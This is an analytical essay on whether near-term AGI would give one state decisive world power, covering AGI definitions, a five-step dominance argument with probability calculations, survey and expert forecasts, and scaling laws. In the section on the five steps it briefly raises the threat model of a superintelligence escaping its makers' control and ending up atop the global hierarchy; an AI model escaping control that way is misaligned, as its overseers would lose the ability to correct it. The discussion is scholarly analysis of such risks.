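# Would near-term artificial general intelligence decide the long-run balance of power?

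## What does it mean to say that AGI would decide the balance of power?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, such as writing software, planning experiments or keeping a company's accounts. Current AI systems do some of this work better than specialists but fail at other parts that a junior office worker could do. Several American and Chinese companies say they aim to build AGI.

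The balance of power is the distribution of economic, military and political capability among states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power that come with it, as a cause of war.

Many strategists, officials and company heads now believe that AGI may arrive within years and that the state which leads in it will dominate the others. This claim is hard to test because its supporters and critics often mean different things by "AGI" and especially by "dominate".

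### Rival definitions of AGI

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the definition above. It also sorts the competing definitions by what an AI system must be able to do. Three of its milestones are far enough apart to cause problems.

The narrowest milestone is research automation, meaning AI that matches or beats people at AI research. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AGI as imminent once AI systems outdo most human experts at machine-learning research. A wider milestone is all cognitive work, including tasks that depend on unwritten know-how. The widest is all work, including physical labour. OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", arguably belongs here because so much valuable work is physical.

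Some of the public disagreement about when AGI will arrive, though by no means all of it, comes from people defining AGI differently. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to automate AI research in 2029, the rest of office work in 2034, and work on building sites and hospital wards in 2045. Asked in 2026 when AGI will come, one says in three years, because she counts automated AI research as AGI, and the other says in nineteen, because he counts only AI that can do the physical work too. They sound like an optimist and a sceptic even though they predict the same events on the same dates.

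The choice of milestone also matters for power. A state whose AI can do AI research may be able to improve that AI quickly but still depend on human workers, including foreign ones, to make ships and missiles. Negele and colleagues think the milestones could well be reached in the order given here, because AI research leaves machine-readable records and gives clear feedback on whether a change worked. If so, a country may have AGI by one definition but no robot factories for an unknown length of time.

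Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence is blurred because some authors define AGI very demandingly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require it to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. AGI in that sense is already most of the way to superintelligence, but under the definition used by Negele and colleagues it need not be. The boldest claims about world power mostly concern superintelligence, so going straight from "AGI by 2030" to "dominance by 2030" leaves out the step from AGI to superintelligence.

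### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind the argument in 1965. A machine more intelligent than people would also be better than people at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent successor. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in discussing fully automated military production and operations.

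In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a tyranny, and it need not be a government at all. One could form if a single agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, then used that lead to keep everyone else from catching up. Bostrom adds that a singleton, once formed, might remain stable forever.

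In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other areas that would enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The holder could be a state, a company or the machine itself.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recast the idea as a contest between Washington and Beijing. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) asserts that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and he thinks a lead of one to three years could be enough. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the United States as being in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In September 2026 the president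 said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues record.

Company heads used similar language. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects examples, including an Anthropic investor pitch that predicted the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, but Negele and colleagues find that its official statements focus more on economic benefits than on winning a race.

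It is uncertain how much of the American language comes from Aschenbrenner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that his essays are reportedly influential in policy circles. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* credits him with much of the idea's recent prominence, and the concrete evidence it offers is a public recommendation from Ivanka Trump.

### Three strengths of "decisive"

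None of these official slogans specifies what the winner wins. There are at least three possibilities, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

In Bostrom's sense, AGI would decide the balance of power if it gave the leading state **world domination**, the ability to disarm or coerce every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. The state need not use this ability. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a stricter test. The state must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to advance, and it must plausibly have the political will to do so, because a weapon that no government would ever fire gives little control over anyone.

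The usual historical comparison shows how hard the test is to apply. For some years after 1945, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several American hawks, including senior officers, advocated preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, readers argued about whether the United States could have dominated the world if it had tried. One thought it could have, by attacking Soviet cities with the few bombs it had in the first year and then quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. If people cannot agree seventy years later on whether an advantage was decisive, a government will have trouble recognising a decisive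 advantage in advance.

Under **lasting hegemony**, rivals keep their sovereignty and perhaps their deterrents, but they can no longer catch up with the leader. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had something like this in mind in 2024 when he hoped that democracies could turn their lead in AI into a "durable advantage" and an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Hegemony would not require a war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how a country could achieve it through economic growth alone, without aggression or breaking international norms. If the leader's advantage grew large enough, hegemony could become domination.

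AI might be one large factor among several, adding greatly to a state's power but leaving rivals able to compensate with industry, allies, geography or nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner accepts that most military technologies work this way, since a country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but he claims that superintelligence is the exception. If he is wrong, developing it first is much less urgent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without a decisive advantage an AI race has no finish line, just as there is no GDP race, and that the losers may eventually catch up.

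Many arguments use evidence for the weakest of these senses to support the strongest. Evidence that AI speeds up weapons design or adds a percentage point to annual growth suggests that AI is a large factor in the balance of power, but it gives almost no support to the claim that one state will be able to disarm the rest.

### The argument in five steps

Amadori and colleagues give the name "dominance doctrine" to the belief that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. Laid out with its timing made explicit, the reasoning needs five things to be true:

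1. AGI comes soon, within about five years.
2. Much stronger systems follow quickly, because AGI can take over the research that produces better AI.
3. One state keeps a lead, and rivals do not copy, steal or rebuild what it has.
4. The lead converts into wealth and military force.
5. The resulting advantage lasts for decades.

The claim also assumes that the leading state controls its AI, an assumption that is rarely quantified separately. Amadori and colleagues regard this assumption as what separates the dominance doctrine from the view that superintelligence would escape its makers. Both views expect similar AI systems. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence might take the world from anarchy to hierarchy, but that if the system escapes control, it may end up at the top of the hierarchy itself.

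The main opposing view is that AI will replace people in many tasks without overturning the existing order, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, secrets leak, and rivals find countermeasures. On this view, AI shifts the balance of power, perhaps substantially, but no single country's lead in AI decides it.

### How the probabilities combine

Suppose someone finds each step fairly likely and gives it 70 percent, on the condition that all the earlier steps have already come true. The probability of the whole argument is the product:

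P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4)

If each of the five steps has a 70 percent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 17 percent. A person can therefore think every step likely and still think the conclusion improbable. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. It is about 59 percent if each step has a 90 percent chance, and about 3 percent if each has a 50 percent chance. If control of the AI is a sixth condition, with an 80 percent chance, the 17 percent falls to about 13.

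Each probability in a list like this should be conditional on the earlier steps being true, but people seldom estimate it that way. They consider each step by itself, write down 70 percent, and multiply as though the steps were independent. If five claims each have a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from zero to 70 percent, depending on how the claims are related.

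These five steps are probably related, most obviously through the speed of progress. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each step has a 90 percent chance of happening if progress is fast and a 50 percent chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 70 percent chance on average. But the chance that all five happen is half of 59 percent plus half of 3 percent, or about 31 percent, nearly double the 17 percent we would get by treating the steps as independent. Each step that happens is also evidence that progress is fast, so after the first four, the chance of the fifth has risen from 70 percent to about 87 percent.

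One would expect such a link because a lead matters more when AI systems improve quickly. A rival six months behind has a slightly worse product if progress is slow, but if systems go from roughly human level to far beyond it in those six months, the rival faces a system different in kind from its own and has no time to prepare a defence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in Grace's reading group that very fast change would tend to produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that in a slow transition several projects may advance at once, with none far ahead.

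Speed can also make a lasting lead less likely, because a government that sees a rival about to gain one has a strong motive to steal the technology, sabotage the data centres or, in the extreme case, start a war while it still can. Amadori and colleagues also question whether the winning state would remain stable internally. So the two-worlds example shows the direction in which the naive sum probably errs, but the size of the error is unknown.

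If AGI takes thirty years, the near-term argument fails at its first step, but the other four steps could still hold when AGI arrives. If each has a 70 percent chance, the chance that all four hold is 24 percent. That figure would be lower by Christiano's reasoning if late arrival also meant slower progress.

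## How soon do forecasters expect AGI?

The near-term argument requires AGI to arrive within about five years, which from late 2026 means by the end of 2031. Forecasts fall on both sides of that date. In October 2026 the *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted AGI for 2027. A few months earlier a panel of experts had given a median of 2050, and one question in a survey of AI researchers produced 2098. The forecasts differ partly because definitions of AGI vary and partly because different people were asked.

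### Surveys

In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers estimated that "high-level machine intelligence" would become 50 percent likely by 2042, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The estimate had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran all four surveys and published the latest in September 2026. For that survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent answered, and 1,580 remained after it removed those invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, gives the main results.

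Each of these years is when the average of respondents' forecasts reaches a 50 percent probability. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked half the respondents in how many years the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asked the other half for the probability in 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. It asked respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, whether or not anyone adopted them, and to assume that science continued without major disruption.

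The researchers also estimated when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and their 50 percent date was 2098. This is hard to reconcile with 2042, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person can presumably do every job. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the dates are 56 years apart, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. If a change of wording can move the answer by half a century, we cannot use the survey to judge whether AGI is more likely in 2030 or 2040.

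The best-documented recent forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is made up of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It uses a very demanding definition of AGI, which requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. By this definition, AGI would not yet have arrived if AI surpassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but not nearly all diplomats.

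The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median of 2047. News reports tend to drop the "if". To get the plain probability of AGI by 2050, we have to multiply:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the experts' answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts the even-odds date in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

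Panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so their dates also include the time needed to convince a majority. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute has already revised its account of an earlier result because the account had not clearly distinguished predicting an event from predicting what panelists would say about it.

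Forecasts are much earlier when AGI is defined more loosely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews conducted in the first nine days of October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22 percent said AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent expected it in three to five years. Overall, 66 percent said it already existed or would within five years. But 52 percent also said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent held both views. The sample is small, but it suggests that roughly a fifth of AI researchers would count existing systems as AGI under this definition.

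### Company heads

The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he estimated five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and now 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is to train a system only on knowledge from before 1912 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that other outlets report different figures for his earlier estimates. It also reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost all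 tasks within two to three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028.

These company heads have reasons to say "soon" that have nothing to do with evidence, since short forecasts attract investors and staff. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously. But company heads see unreleased models and know what their next training runs will look like. Negele and colleagues think both points matter, and add that the same leaders were comparatively accurate about earlier jumps in capability.

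Ordinary employees of these companies also seem to differ from outsiders. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier companies. This difference could bias the AI Impacts survey, which probably undercounts company researchers because their employers publish less and less at the venues it samples. Company researchers may be less sceptical because they know more or because they have convinced one another, and we can't tell which from interviews.

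### Forecasting platforms and models

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a long-running question on when the "first general AI system" will arrive. The definition is fairly demanding and includes robotics tasks, such as assembling a scale model. According to Negele and colleagues, the median forecast in 2020 put arrival about 50 years away. By late 2024, the median was 2031, with a 25 percent chance of arrival by 2027.

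The researchers in the AI Impacts survey, who answered at about the same time, estimated a 50% chance by 2042. Their question was more demanding because it covered every task, so the choice of forecasters may not entirely explain the eleven-year gap.

The forecasts above all rest on judgement, but forecasters can also calculate a date from a model of what drives AI progress. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed both kinds of forecast for "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to Negele and colleagues, its weighted average for the models was 8 percent by 2030 and 27 percent by 2050, compared with 25 percent and 57 percent for the judgement-based forecasts. Some of these older models started from the amount of computation in the human brain or in evolution, and others from a general base rate for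 ambitious research projects. These starting points contain little information about how good current AI is.

Newer models start from measured AI performance and give much earlier dates. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They first forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

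The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, partly because the group expected a smaller boost from AI that helps with AI research. The dates had moved slightly earlier by August 2026, and they moved much earlier in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

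The main cause was a single report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They then tried several simpler extrapolations. Most pointed to the second half of 2027, and one pointed to mid-2028.

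The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several rely on the same recent acceleration, or on staff reports and ratings from within AI companies. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3-fold or as high as 3-fold. At 1.3, the same calculation gives only about a 1.2-fold speed-up due to AI, which removes much of the case for moving the forecast. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not determine why their model had been wrong. Their update is a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but it is much too new and too dependent on one estimate to replace the other evidence.

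Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe, combined forecasts with a check for bottlenecks in data, computing power and algorithms. They found no bottleneck that clearly rules out near-term AGI and concluded that it could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, with a "non-trivial chance" of an earlier arrival. They state that they are not claiming AGI is likely on any particular timeline, although people sometimes cite this window as a prediction. They used no sources published after November 2025.

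### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | When made | What counts as AGI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Same survey, other question | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", as reported by Negele and colleagues | Late 2024 | Demanding tests, including robotics | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |
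| Negele and colleagues for RAND Europe | December 2025 | Matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausible in 2030–2040, possibly earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
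| Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, as reported by Playtech | October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 22% say it exists; 66% say now or within five years |
| Demis Hassabis, as reported by Tom's Guide | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | No definition | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

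The *State of AI Report* differs from the other forecasts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report grades its own predictions every year and is fairly strict: it counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But nobody will be able to grade its "AGI 2027" prediction, because the report does not say what would count as fulfilling it.

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability, as well as about how to define AGI. Lifland and colleagues set a bar at least as high as the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet they think a system that meets it may well exist before 2028, while the Institute's median expert gives it about a 40 percent chance by 2050. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that differences between the Institute's experts account for roughly half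 of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

### Who has been right so far?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, but forecasters have made many predictions about the steps towards it. Most of their predictions about tests of AI ability underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. In the same tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

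Forecasters continued to make these errors after they had seen modern chatbots. In spring 2026 the Institute's panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters said 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, compares a wider set of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that in 2025 he predicted AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and that most of the panel expected less. The score was 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the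 companies passed $100 billion in July. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a major unsolved mathematics problem around 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, though formal validation could take years.

Todd has a stake in this, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he counts his own wrong forecasts, and in those about AI ability he had also expected slower progress than occurred.

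Forecasters have made smaller errors about AI's use and economic effects than about its benchmark scores. Most expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Most also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So it would be a mistake to apply the FrontierMath error directly to AGI forecasts. Benchmarks consist of well-specified problems with checkable answers, and a lot of cognitive work has neither. The record is good evidence that experts underestimate how fast AI improves at benchmark problems, but weaker evidence that AI will be able to do most people's jobs sooner than they expect.

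Company leaders, by contrast, have tended to predict progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. The fourth was an older claim by Geoffrey Hinton about radiologists. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely than average to be wrong. Todd is kinder to the company heads, saying that someone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. The same correction would turn Amodei's AGI forecast of two to three years into two to nine years.

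### How accurate was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many dated predictions, and many people have misread it. It describes a race in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within a few years. Its authors chose 2027 because it was their modal year, the single most likely one, but they did not think AGI was more likely than not by then. If someone gives 20 percent to 2027 and 10 percent to each of the next three years, the mode is 2027, but the median, the date by which the odds reach 50 percent, is the end of 2030. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, several major newspapers later compared the old modal dates with new medians and greatly overstated how far the forecasts had moved back.

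By August 2026, sixteen months after publication, the authors judged that events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, which amounts to about eleven to fourteen months of predicted progress. Some things moved faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues calculate that the boost AI gives to AI research is now five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true, because progress can be behind schedule overall while currently moving faster than planned. This is a strong record for a scenario that critics dismissed as science fiction, but its most dramatic predictions have yet to be tested.

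### How much weight can the dates bear?

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an earlier review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none was especially reliable. That still seems right, and it is a reason to consider several forecasts rather than rely on one, though it doesn't make every date equally plausible.

In this section, AGI has the meaning Negele and colleagues give it, which covers most useful cognitive work but no physical labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts imply that AGI has a low chance of arriving before 2030, probably under 10 percent. That looks too low here, because the Institute uses a much stricter definition and the speed of progress has repeatedly surprised its panel. Lifland and colleagues would put the probability well above 50 percent, but their latest revision depends heavily on one uncertain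 estimate, and less than a year earlier they had revised their forecast in the opposite direction. A probability of about one in three seems reasonable. A government should certainly plan for that chance, but it would be reckless to base all its plans on AGI arriving before 2030.

A probability of perhaps 55 to 60 percent is defensible for AGI arriving before 2035. In late 2024, the Metaculus median for a system that also handles robotics was 2031, and by 2035 half of RAND Europe's window will have passed. For arrival before 2050, the probability is about 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent covers the possibility that present methods lack something essential that nobody finds in the next quarter-century, or that governments stop the work. All three numbers are judgements, and someone who puts more trust in the Institute's panel could reasonably halve the first.

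On these figures, the chance of AGI by the end of 2031, the first step of the near-term argument, is about 45 percent, rather than the 70 percent assumed in the earlier illustration. If the other four steps stay at 70 percent each, the chance that the whole argument holds drops from 17 percent to about 11 percent. The same figures imply a further chance of about 35 percent that AGI arrives between 2032 and 2050, which is too late for the near-term argument but well within the planning horizon for submarines and power stations.

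## Do short forecasts depend on continued scaling, and can it continue?

Most forecasts of AGI before the early 2030s extend a recent trend that depends on fast growth in the computing power, data and money that companies put into AI. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies expect performance to keep rising predictably with model size, data and computing power. He says superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if they are right, but he does not assume that they are.

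### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. A loss of zero would mean that it gave every correct next piece a probability of 100 percent. Researchers found that loss falls in a regular way as they build bigger models and train them on more text. The best-known version comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models and published this formula in 2022:

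L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes.

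Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at roughly 0.3. Ten to the power of 0.3 is about two, so ten times as many parameters halves the size penalty, and ten times as much data halves the data penalty. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so each halving of both penalties takes about 100 times as much compute. Steady progress of this kind therefore requires exponential growth in the inputs. Negele and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 100-fold increase takes just under three years.

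Lower loss does not translate directly into useful ability. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it easy, so a model can get much better at algebra while its average hardly changes. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 99 percent of the time, it completes the whole task 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A tiny improvement in accuracy can therefore turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, but it may make no practical difference if the task needs a skill the model lacks. A forecast of AGI must also predict ability at work from compute or loss, and there is no comparably precise formula for that.

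### Effective compute and newer kinds of scaling

Better algorithms let a company get the same performance from less compute. Negele and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Effective compute combines this gain with the growth in compute itself:

5 × 2.8 = 14-fold growth a year

This is close to their 15-fold figure. The algorithmic part is very uncertain. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate it at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

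Since 2024 companies have also scaled up reinforcement learning. A model attempts many hard problems, software or another AI checks the answers, and training the model on its own attempts strengthens the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers. Companies also let a finished model reason for longer, or make many attempts in parallel, before it answers. This uses more computing power per question but requires no new training, and it improves answers, though the gains eventually shrink.

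Compute for reinforcement learning could grow unusually fast at first because it started small. If reinforcement learning takes up 1 percent of a company's training compute, the company can increase it fifty-fold by raising that share to half, without buying more chips. After that, the share can at most double, and then compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may come from this one-off reallocation. If so, a forecaster who extends the recent trend is assuming a gain that companies can't repeat.

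### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation, checked against events

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner based a case for AGI by 2027 directly on growth in effective compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 had used 2,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and better algorithms had multiplied effective compute by another 10 to 100. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He expected effective compute to grow another 1,000 to 1,000,000 times in four years, and thought this could produce a model able to do an expert's whole job remotely. He gave no probability, but thought the possibility should be taken extremely seriously.

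His forecasts of the inputs have held up well. Growth of 14-fold a year is about 38,000-fold over four years, near the middle of his range on a logarithmic scale. He expected the largest computing cluster of 2026 to draw about one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts. He thought AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent on the year before, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. Not all of that spending is for AI.

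The link between compute and ability has held up less clearly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that companies had made several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, yet no very large jump had followed. Progress on software tasks was perhaps 50 percent faster than its historical rate. Negele and colleagues are more impressed by the same period, citing research that found the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 comparable to that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They think the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the improvement harder to notice.

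Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, but in late 2026 no AI system can simply take over a remote worker's job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents have a 46 percent success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The comparison with schoolchildren was always the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because AI doesn't improve in the order that children do. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude could sometimes do hours of work that would challenge a junior software engineer, but it could not reliably run a small vending-machine business.

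Aschenbrenner also explained why a near date depends on scaling. He expected growth in effective compute to slow around the end of the decade, once a single training run costs about a trillion dollars, chipmakers have used up the one-time gains from designing chips for AI, and researchers have found the easiest algorithmic improvements. AGI comes soon if the current surge reaches the effective compute it needs, but otherwise the wait could be long. Another 50,000-fold increase would take four years at 15-fold growth a year, but almost ten at threefold.

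### How long can the inputs keep growing?

In its main study of the question, published in 2024, Epoch AI found that compute could keep growing at roughly its current pace until 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it, and that electricity was a tighter limit than chip production. In a 2025 compute forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that the chip supply chain could probably keep up. Negele and colleagues cite a projection that AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts of peak power worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total generating capacity.

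Power shortages reportedly delayed several data centres in 2025. Companies have responded by reviving nuclear plants, bringing in mobile gas generators, converting old cryptocurrency mines and spreading training runs over several sites. Negele and colleagues think that power shortages are unlikely to halt scaling soon, and that projects already planned or under construction should support about two more model generations. Experts they cite were confident that a training run would reach 10^29 operations before 2030, roughly 1,000 times as many as the largest run of 2025.

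A slowdown in scaling is more plausible than a halt. Two Epoch AI researchers, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, argued in 2025 that compute growth will slow because projects are taking longer to build. A company that goes from 1,000 chips to 10,000 may only have to buy servers, but one that goes from 100,000 to a million may have to build a power station first. Their argument is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier study, which was about what was feasible with enough money and determination.

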